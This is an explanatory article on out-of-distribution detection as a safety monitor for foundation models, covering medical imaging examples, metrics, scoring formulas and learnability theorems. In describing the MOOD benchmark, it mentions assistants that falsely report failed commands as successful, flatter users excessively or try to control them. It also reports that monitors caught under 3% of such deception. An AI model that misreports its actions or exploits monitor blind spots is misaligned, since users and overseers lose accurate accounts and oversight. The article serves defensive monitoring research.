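# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety mechanism for foundation models

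## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what a detector does with it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for recognising when a machine-learning system's input or output is unlike the data its developers treat as familiar. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input or output is, and the system can then block it, hold it back or pass it to a person. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Developers now also apply these methods to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

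For example, the medical AI company Harrison.ai trained Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model that drafts radiology reports and is not cleared for clinical use, on about 6.5 million imaging studies. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes a test in which researchers used an image generator to make a realistic chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest. The model treated the image as genuine, reported a left breast prosthesis, and kept to that reading with high confidence when the researchers challenged it. Nothing in the answer would have warned a reader, although an apple and an implant do look somewhat alike on an X-ray. On another odd input, Röntgen's famous early X-ray of a hand, the model answered correctly and its confidence score fell slightly, to 0.76 from about 0.80 on ordinary cases. Two images are too few to show how often either outcome occurs. The company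 describes the confidence signal as not yet reliable, and its own system rejects inputs that it identifies as OOD.

Unusual images also come from real patients. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 medical images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. When "Unsure" was an option, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images, compared with 3.1% of the typical ones. A model's stated uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether an input is familiar, which is the main reason for building a separate detector.

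### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An input is unfamiliar only relative to the reference data, the examples to which developers fit the detector. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the reference data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, gives a formal definition. A second distribution is OOD if, for any share δ below 1, some region contains more than δ of its probability and practically none of the reference distribution's, which means the two hardly overlap. The detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and flags the input when S(x) reaches a threshold λ.

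Researchers distinguish two kinds of data shift. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs, P(x), that leaves the right answer for each input, P(y|x), unchanged. Semantic shift introduces categories that are absent from the training labels. OOD inputs also differ in degree, from near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the reference data, to far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. The medical row in the table below follows the *OpenMIBOOD* benchmark (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025); the other rows are illustrations. The last two columns both involve semantic shift.

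| Field | Reference data | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Brain MRI scans of healthy people and Alzheimer's patients | The same type of scan from another scanner | Brain scans with stroke lesions | Scans of the heart or abdomen |
| Driving | Daytime road images with labels for cars, people and signs | The same roads at night | A horse-drawn cart in the lane | The inside of a car wash |
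| Finance | Card payments with labels for known kinds of fraud | The same customers' payments in the holiday season | A kind of fraud that has no label | Share-trading records |
| Cybersecurity | One office's network traffic with labels for known attacks | The same programs after a router upgrade | A new attack through a familiar program | Sensor readings from factory machines |

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog, and they want the classifier to handle it. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that in medicine, where training data are scarce, detecting scans from an unfamiliar machine may be more useful than trying to make the classifier robust to them. The broad definition of OOD, which is any difference in distribution, covers both kinds of shift. The line between near-OOD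 and far-OOD is also partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test sets for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied categories, by meaning alone, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed, which makes the near-OOD sets harder by construction.

An unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and a model can answer it correctly, just as it can get a familiar one wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), therefore separates OOD detection from misclassification detection, which looks for errors on familiar data. It also separates OOD detection from anomaly detection, the usual term in fraud and network security, which typically learns from normal examples without labelled categories. This second boundary is loose in practice, because a chatbot's detector often has only a set of acceptable conversations to learn from, which makes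 it similar to an anomaly detector.

### Choosing the reference data for a foundation model

Three types of foundation model matter here. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, usually by predicting one token (a short piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it about a scan or a road scene. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. It generates an image or video by starting from noise and removing a little at each step, usually to match a written instruction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three and the ways they fail.

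"Unlike the training data" has a fairly clear meaning for an image classifier with a published training set, but not for a foundation model. Lin and colleagues note that most mainstream vision-language models are closed or release only their parameters, so outsiders cannot inspect the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds that a model may look robust simply because a benchmark resembles something in its pretraining data. Even if the data were disclosed, the meaning would remain unclear, because these models learn from web-scale collections with no fixed list of categories against which to check a new input.

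Training also happens in stages that use different data. Pretraining uses a vast general collection, and post-training then uses a much smaller set of instructions, model answers and human preferences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input can be ID for one stage and OOD for another. A coding request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the instruction data. If the model fails on that request, the problem is following instructions rather than missing knowledge, and the two problems need different remedies.

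One solution is to build a model whose training data the researchers control completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small language model trained only on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes. Typos are then certainly OOD, and the experimenters can set the amount of shift by misspelling more or fewer words. The experiment is well controlled, but its results may not carry over to a model trained on much of the internet.

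In practice, developers of working systems choose reference data to suit their purpose, and may use the post-training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MOOD around a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and fitted their main OOD detectors to the safe ones. They acknowledge that some of their test cases are not new relative to pretraining, but argue that gaps in post-training are the ones that matter because a model mostly learns there which behaviour is acceptable. This is plausible but remains an assumption.

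A hospital would naturally use its own scans as reference data, because imaging protocols and patients differ between hospitals. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that a model trained on one hospital's X-rays may struggle with another's. A company that wants a general model to do one job can use the approved uses as its reference data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) does this with a small auxiliary model that learns the general model's usual patterns of internal activity within the permitted domain.

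The choice of reference data strongly affects what a detector flags. In the MOOD experiments, Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was missing from the reference data. A monitor that included an OOD detector flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data, the monitor flagged only 7.6% and still caught as many unsafe conversations as before. The conversations and the underlying language model were unchanged. Because a detector measures distance from the reference data, a careless choice of that data can lead it to flag harmless conversations from a whole group of users.

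### Where the detector sits

An OOD detector is one kind of monitor, meaning any component that watches a running model and can flag its inputs or outputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) divides monitors into those for OOD inputs, attacks and output failures. OOD detectors are most often paired with a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. An OOD detector may catch failures that the guard model misses. Feng and colleagues describe an assistant that tells a user a software command succeeded when it had failed. In the guard model's training data, such commands always succeed and are labelled "safe", so it passes the conversation, whereas an OOD detector may react to the unfamiliar error message. However, on Feng and colleagues' test set for this kind of deception,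 every combination of monitors in the main comparison caught less than 3% of cases.

A detector can sit in three places. The earliest is on the input, before the model runs, where it can catch a scan of the wrong body part or a missing scan. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked leading VLMs about images that were never supplied, as happens when an upload fails, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asking the VLM to check its own input is a weak substitute for a separate detector. In tests reported in *MedObvious* (2026), 17 VLMs were unreliable at spotting images with the wrong anatomy, orientation or scan type. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate check that measures how well a question matches its accompanying image. This tests relevance more than familiarity, but it can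 screen inputs in the same way, and all the checks that run outside the VLM add only about 6.5% to its running time.

The detector can also read the model's internal activity during generation. The confidence score in Harrison.Rad 1.5 does this by combining three signals at the last token of the answer: how widely the model spreads its attention, how much its attention components disagree, and how much the size of its internal representation varies from layer to layer. Reading these signals requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a closed model over the internet usually don't have.

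Last, the detector can examine the finished output before the user sees it. In a fuller version of Miah and colleagues' system, the VLM writes its answer, and the system either releases it or replaces it with a refusal. The model has to generate the whole answer even if the system then rejects it, but this check can catch failures that appear only in the output. In three of the seven MOOD test sets of unsafe behaviour, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are strange, for example extreme flattery or an assistant that tries to control the user, so a detector that checks only prompts would miss them.

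When the detector flags an input, the system can refuse, withhold the answer, look up more information, switch to another tool, hand control to a person or report the case to the developer.

### How researchers measure a detector

A monitor's recall is the share of cases it should flag that it actually flags. Its false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold score above which the monitor flags a case raises both. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations score above it, and measure recall on each set of unsafe conversations.

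AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random OOD case scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still have modest recall at a strict threshold. For example, if the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a recall of only about 30% at a false positive rate of 1%.

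Papers define FPR95 in two opposite ways. It is the error rate on one group, either ID or OOD inputs, when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats ID examples as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) does the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD examples as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD the positive class but set the threshold so that 95% of ID data are correctly identified as ID. Taken literally, that would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every detector.

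The choice of positive class changes what an FPR95 of 30% means for anyone running a system. If in-distribution inputs count as positive, the detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs and misses 30% of OOD inputs. If OOD inputs count as positive, it misses 5% of OOD inputs and flags 30% of ordinary ones. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, provided the direction of the score is reversed too.

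None of these measures accounts for how rare the cases a monitor looks for are. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. A monitor with 50% recall, slightly better than the best average in the main MOOD comparison, catches 500 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so fewer than 5% of its 10,490 flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of conversations that are unsafe. If 1 conversation in 100 were unsafe, about a third of the same monitor's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct at 1 in 1,000, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

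Test sets usually contain a far larger share of bad cases than real traffic does, which can make a headline figure too high or too low. Miah and colleagues report that their image check, used alone, wrongly passes 7.5% of all cases. Three quarters of their test cases are invalid by design, so the check passes 10% of the invalid ones. In a service where only 1 request in 100 was invalid, the same check would wrongly pass 0.1% of all requests.

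Real traffic also contains harmless material that the reference data lack, and a false positive rate measured on familiar conversations doesn't account for it. Suppose that 10,000 of the million conversations were harmless and in Swahili, and that the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, as happened in the MOOD experiment before the researchers added Swahili examples. False flags would roughly double, from 9,990 to 19,730, and the share of flags that were correct would fall to about 2.5%.

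## How the main detection scores are computed

A detector can compute its score S(x) from a model's final outputs, its internal activations, or the probability that a language model assigns to a text. Lu and colleagues sort detectors by whether they require retraining the model, a distinction that matters to a hospital or bank that buys a ready-made model. Most of the scores below need no retraining. In every formula here, a higher score means a less familiar input, though several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

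### Softmax confidence and energy

An image classifier ends by computing one number, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the largest of these probabilities as a measure of familiarity, so S(x) = 1 − max p_i. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The probability itself is a poor guide to familiarity. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually received even higher probabilities, and the AUROC was 0.90. Inflated probabilities can therefore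 still rank inputs usefully, as long as the developer sets the threshold from data instead of taking the probabilities literally.

Softmax keeps only the differences between logits and loses their overall size. Take a classifier with two categories. Logits of (5, 1) give a top probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, and logits of (14, 10) give exactly the same. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement, keeps the size:

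E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j)

The two inputs now have energies of about −5.02 and −14.02, a difference of 9, so the second counts as far more familiar. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of reference data, so the size of the logits helps indicate how familiar an input is. They also show that log(max p_i) = E(x) + max f_i. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score.

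In one of their examples, a classifier of everyday photographs gave a familiar picture a top probability of 1.00 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. Across six OOD test sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, 51% of OOD images passed with softmax and 33% with energy. But *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both scores on 44 classifiers trained for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and on average about 53% of OOD images passed with either. This may be partly because some categories get larger logits whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each category's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

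Both scores depend on how strongly the evidence supports the known categories, so they measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found both false alarms and missed detections. Familiar photographs that contain several objects have several defensible labels, so the classifier's confidence is low and the detector tends to flag them. Images of striped textures belonged to none of the classifier's categories, yet its confidence was as high for them as for familiar photographs.

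Unlike an LLM, a guard model has a short list of categories for a whole conversation ("safe" and "unsafe"), so a developer can compute both scores from the guard model's logits. With some VLMs, a developer can replace the logits with the similarity between an image and the name of each permitted category.

### Distances between internal activations

Before a network produces its output, it represents the input as a long list of numbers, its activations. Distance scores compare the activations for a new input with those for the reference data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the standard version for neural networks. The developer runs the labelled reference data through the model and records an activation vector z for each example. From these vectors the developer computes a mean μ_c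 for each category c, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all categories, that describes how widely the vectors spread around their means in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance from a new input to category c is

D_c(x) = √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

and the score is the smallest of these distances.

Suppose the activations on the reference data have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. The standard deviation is 2 along the first coordinate, so (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 along the second coordinate, so (0, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 4. Lee and colleagues leave out the square root, which gives 1 and 16 and does not change the ranking. They also compute the score at several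 layers of the network and add the results with learned weights.

The method can work without categories. For the MOOD benchmark, Feng and colleagues fitted a single mean and covariance to the final-layer activations of safe conversations. They used activations from the trained guard model, which worked better than activations from the same language model before guard training.

The distance assumes that each category forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein found that this assumption fails for many models. In one of them, any input with a short activation vector got a small distance, so the detector missed OOD images with short vectors. Plain single-colour images, which should be easy to catch, often produce short vectors. Dividing every vector by its own length before fitting and scoring reduced the share of OOD images that this model's detector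 missed from 58% to 31% on one OOD test set.

A different weakness appears with near-OOD inputs. Every coordinate adds to the distance, including the many that vary for reasons unrelated to the categories, and their combined noise can swamp the few that matter. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a background term:

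S(x) = min_c [D_c²(x) − D₀²(x)]

Here D₀ is the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the reference data without labels. Suppose two equally common categories are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The combined data then have a variance of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. An input at (0, 0), halfway between the categories, could be something new. An input at (3, 3.5) matches the second category on the first coordinate but has an odd value on the second, which doesn't distinguish the categories, perhaps because of unusual lighting. The plain squared distances to the nearest centre are 9 and 12.25, so the oddly lit input looks less familiar. The relative scores are 9 and −0.9, so the input at (0, 0) now looks less familiar.

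The subtraction can also remove useful information. An input at (3, 10) would get the same relative score of −0.9, although no reference example resembles it. The gain also depends on the model. Ren and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to detect requests that an automated assistant doesn't support. With the pretrained model, the relative version raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning on the supported requests, both versions reached about 0.98. With one unlabelled cloud, as in MOOD, the two terms are identical, so the relative score is always zero, unless the developer fits the background to other data.

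Nearest-neighbour distance drops the assumption about shape altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every reference vector to length 1 and store it. For a new input they scale its vector z* in the same way, measure the ordinary distance to each stored vector, sort the distances, and use the k-th smallest:

S(x) = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖

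In the ImageNet experiment, the detector accepted about 99% of OOD images without the scaling and 38% with it. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the closest one prevents a single stray reference example from making an odd input look familiar. However, a small group may then need more than k examples in the reference data before the detector accepts its members. If the reference data held 20 Swahili conversations and k were 50, the fiftieth neighbour of a new Swahili conversation would have to be in another language, and the score could stay high.

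Using stored reference data added modest overhead in these experiments. Searching all of ImageNet's training images raised the processing time from 7.0 to about 10.5 milliseconds per image. Keeping a random 1% of the images, and reducing k from 1,000 to 10, brought the time back to 7.0 milliseconds with almost the same detection performance.

Distance-based scores cannot separate inputs that the model represents alike. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Telling the three training classes apart did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance.

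### Likelihood, perplexity and likelihood ratios

A language model already assigns a probability to text, which gives a score without any categories. The probability of a text of T tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Every extra token multiplies in another number below 1, so long texts come out as less probable than short ones even when they are perfectly ordinary. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens:

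Perplexity(x) = exp[−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})]

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in the safe conversations in their reference data, and used its perplexity on new conversations as the score. If the model gives every token in a conversation a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, however long the conversation is.

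Averaging can also hide a few surprising tokens in a long text. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.0001 and all the others have 0.5. The perplexity is 4.69 in a text of 10 tokens, 2.18 in 100 tokens and 2.02 in 1,000 tokens, compared with 2 for a text without the odd token. Feng and colleagues saw this effect when they tested perplexity, which worked well on extreme flattery, where many tokens are surprising, but poorly on false reports about software commands, where only a few are. A detector could score the most surprising passage instead of the average, but then any rare name or typing error might set it off.

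Generative models can also assign high probability to unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that the likelihoods of image-generating models cannot alone identify inputs like the training set. For instance, models trained on everyday photographs gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to everyday photographs. Some later detectors therefore test whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value on reference data, a property called typicality. Detectors built on diffusion models often add noise to an image and measure how well the model restores it.

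Comparing two models is another way round the problem. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a general language model with a copy fine-tuned on the reference data:

S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

The best possible test would be the ratio of an input's probability under the OOD distribution to its probability under the reference distribution. The OOD distribution is unknown, so the score uses the general model instead, assuming that unfamiliar inputs will at least be ordinary human language.

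Suppose the tuned model was fine-tuned on legal documents. A long contract gets a log-probability of −300 from the general model and −250 from the tuned one. Its score is the general model's log-probability minus the tuned model's, or −50. A recipe gets −200 from the general model and −230 from the tuned one, so its score is +30. The tuned model alone would rank the contract as less familiar than the recipe, because −250 is lower than −230. The ratio ranks them correctly because length and general difficulty affect both models' log-probabilities, so their effects largely cancel. Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea to activations, using a ratio between two bell-shaped distributions.

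Zhang and colleagues compared the likelihood ratio with the plain likelihood, using newsgroup posts as the reference data and short movie-review sentences as OOD inputs. The plain likelihood from a Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, while the ratio scored 1.000. Text length probably explains most of the reversal. When the OOD texts were full-length film reviews, the plain likelihood's AUROC rose to about 0.76.

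The ratio is less reliable for short questions because they contain little text, so Zhang and colleagues have the fine-tuned model answer first and then score the question and answer together. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a model tuned on mathematics calculated that 60% of the states have them, multiplied that by 50, and answered 30. Such an answer gives much stronger evidence that the question is out of distribution than the question alone does. The method can also fail when both models assign a text equally low probability, as they might with gibberish. The log-ratio is then near zero, so an extremely unfamiliar text can appear only moderately unfamiliar.

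### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task with some random variation. The hope is that they agree where the training data settled the answer and diverge where the data did not. If H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, the disagreement among the members is

S(x) = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

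Suppose two guard models classify an input as "safe" or "unsafe". If one gives "safe" a probability of 99% and the other 1%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is 0.92 bits. If both models give 50%, the average and each model alone have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. The first case looks like a question whose answer training didn't determine, and the second like one that the models have learned is hard.

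In practice, the ensemble members may be too similar to disagree. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest of their five "unsafe" scores, which is simpler than the formula above and also rises when all five agree that a conversation is unsafe. The models' outputs were so highly correlated that the ensemble caught slightly fewer unsafe conversations than a single guard model, 37.1% on average instead of 38.8%. Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that the plausible models converge as reference data grows, so disagreement shrinks everywhere, even on inputs that are still OOD.

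### Training on stand-in outliers

Outlier exposure changes the model instead of reading a finished one. The developer collects stand-in outliers, such as miscellaneous web images, and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the training objective, which the developer minimises, as

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over reference data + β × average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

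CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target answer a low probability. The target for a reference example is its correct label y. For an outlier it is u, an even split across all categories, so with ten categories the model should give each one 10%. The weight β sets how much the outliers count in the training loss. After training, the developer can use softmax confidence as before.

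Liu and colleagues train on the energy instead. They penalise familiar inputs whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below a second, higher limit. The penalty is the square of the gap. With limits of −20 and −5, a familiar input at −12 receives a penalty of 8² = 64, and an outlier at −7 receives 2² = 4. In their experiments on everyday photographs, this training reduced the share of OOD images accepted as familiar from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

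These are large gains, but they depend on how well the stand-ins represent the inputs the system will later receive. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of the energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the reference data from the training outliers, which makes the method similar to a guard model. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped on most test sets of new categories but not on handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers in training. Under covariate shift, it also reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. It could therefore hurt performance for a developer who wants the model to work on images from an unfamiliar scanner, not merely flag them.

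### Setting the threshold and combining scores

A developer can set a detector's threshold without any OOD data. They choose an acceptable false positive rate α, score n familiar examples, sort the scores from low to high, and use the one at position n(1 − α) as the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses this rule for nearest-neighbour distances. With 1,000 examples and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and ten examples score above it. Image researchers more often use α = 5%, which accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

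The examples used to set the threshold should be held out from the data used to fit the detector. A detector tends to score the data it was fitted to as too familiar; a stored example, for instance, is at distance zero from itself. A threshold based on such scores would be too low and would flag more ordinary inputs than planned. The threshold is also less precise when there are few held-out examples. MOOD has 2,160 safe, familiar conversations for this purpose, so only about 22 of them score above a 1% threshold, and chance alone could put the true false positive rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. This procedure does not measure recall, which depends on OOD inputs that the developer has not seen.

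Different scores react to different kinds of unfamiliarity, so it is natural to combine them. Feng and colleagues add a guard model's score to an OOD score with a weight w:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + w × S_OOD(x)

The distance needs a weight, w, because Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. Suppose one conversation has a guard score of 3 and a distance of 60, and another has −2 and 95. With w = 1, the totals are 63 and 93, and the guard score hardly matters. With w = 0.1, the totals are 9.0 and 7.5, and the guard score determines which conversation ranks higher. To combine two OOD scores, Feng and colleagues put both on a common scale and average them.

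The developer gives the OOD score the largest weight, w, that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing w this way requires no OOD examples. The developer then sets a new threshold for the combined score. Two separate alarms, each with a 1% false positive rate, could instead flag up to 2% of ordinary conversations.

A weighted sum of scores helps only if the scores fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance, which improved detection for some models and test sets but not consistently. Both scores depend on the same activations, so the sum also fails when those activations don't separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

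The choice of score often depends on how much access the user has to the model. A customer who sees only a closed model's finished text can compute scores by running a second, open model on the same text. The computation described below is in addition to running the main model.

| Score | Access needed | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Category probabilities | Almost none |
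| Energy | Logits | Almost none |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations for new inputs and reference data | One fit, then a small calculation per input |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, plus category labels or separate background data | A second fit and distance |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Activations for new inputs and reference data | Storing and searching the reference vectors |
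| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Usually fine-tuning and running a separate language model |
| Likelihood ratio | Token probabilities from a general model and its fine-tuned copy | Running both models on each text |
| Ensemble disagreement | Outputs of several models | Training and running every member |
| Outlier exposure | The ability to retrain the model, plus stand-in outliers | Retraining, then almost none per input |

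## What has been proved about the limits of detection

The scores described so far reduce each input to a single number, and most use only ID data. Both features limit what a detector can guarantee. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that if a score can give different inputs the same value, it does no better than chance against at least one OOD distribution. Inputs from that distribution differ from the ID data but have the same distribution of scores, so the result holds even when the developer knows the ID distribution exactly.

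In one of their examples, the familiar inputs are pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂) that form a round, bell-shaped cloud around (0, 0), and the detector flags points where the density is low. The OOD inputs come from the same cloud, except that x₂ changes sign whenever the two numbers have opposite signs. This puts all the OOD points in two of the four quarters of the plane, so their distribution is different. But each point is as far from the centre as before, so its score is unchanged and the AUROC is 0.5. A detector that used the signs would do better, but it would fail on some other shift.

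### Learning from familiar data alone

Real developers have only a sample from the ID distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a learning algorithm can succeed with such a sample and no OOD examples. The algorithm must choose a classifier h from a set H. The classifier puts each input into one of the known categories or into one extra category, "OOD". If a share α of the inputs is OOD during use, the classifier's expected error, or risk, is

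R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is the risk on familiar inputs and R_out the risk on OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk available in H as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. In ordinary supervised learning, such guarantees can hold for every possible distribution. Fang and colleagues show that in OOD detection they cannot.

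Their necessary condition is that, for every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

where each minimum is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can reach or approach. In words, a single classifier must be able to do about as well as possible on familiar inputs and on OOD inputs at the same time. The algorithm does not know α, so its choice has to be nearly optimal whether OOD inputs are rare or common. For a single pair of distributions, the condition is also sufficient.

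The equation fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and flagging everything makes none on OOD inputs, so both minimums on the right are zero. No classifier achieves both, because half of each group lies between 0.5 and 1. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the best choice is to accept that region, at an error rate of 5%. If 90% are OOD, the best choice is to flag it. A detector cannot learn from the familiar examples which case applies.

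The broadest impossibility theorem follows from this. If every combination of ID and OOD distributions is possible, OOD detection is not learnable for any H containing detectors that differ in which inputs they flag. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC.

Another of their theorems shows that learning can fail even when the two distributions never produce the same input. It fails if H has a finite VC dimension, contains a classifier to flag any given input, and places no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way, and in supervised learning a finite one normally makes learning possible.

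For detectors that apply softmax confidence or energy to a standard neural network, a large enough network can learn to handle all non-overlapping cases if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number can be enormous. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images are possible, and a guarantee that relies only on this number being finite has no practical value.

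### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that OOD detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition of learning. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the sample size may depend on the distribution. The algorithm draws familiar examples until it reaches a stopping condition, and it then meets the error target with high probability, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

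The simplest positive result applies when every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar input. A detector can then accept any new input within τ of a stored familiar example and flag the rest, much like the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. It never accepts an OOD input, so its only errors are false alarms.

If the familiar inputs are numbers in an interval of length 1 and τ is 0.1, the interval divides into ten cells, and one example in a cell covers the whole cell. With 1,000 examples, the expected false positive rate is at most about 0.4%, whatever the distribution within the interval. If the length of the interval is unknown, the developer can keep collecting examples until new ones rarely fall outside the covered region, but cannot fix the number in advance, so the learning is non-uniform rather than uniform.

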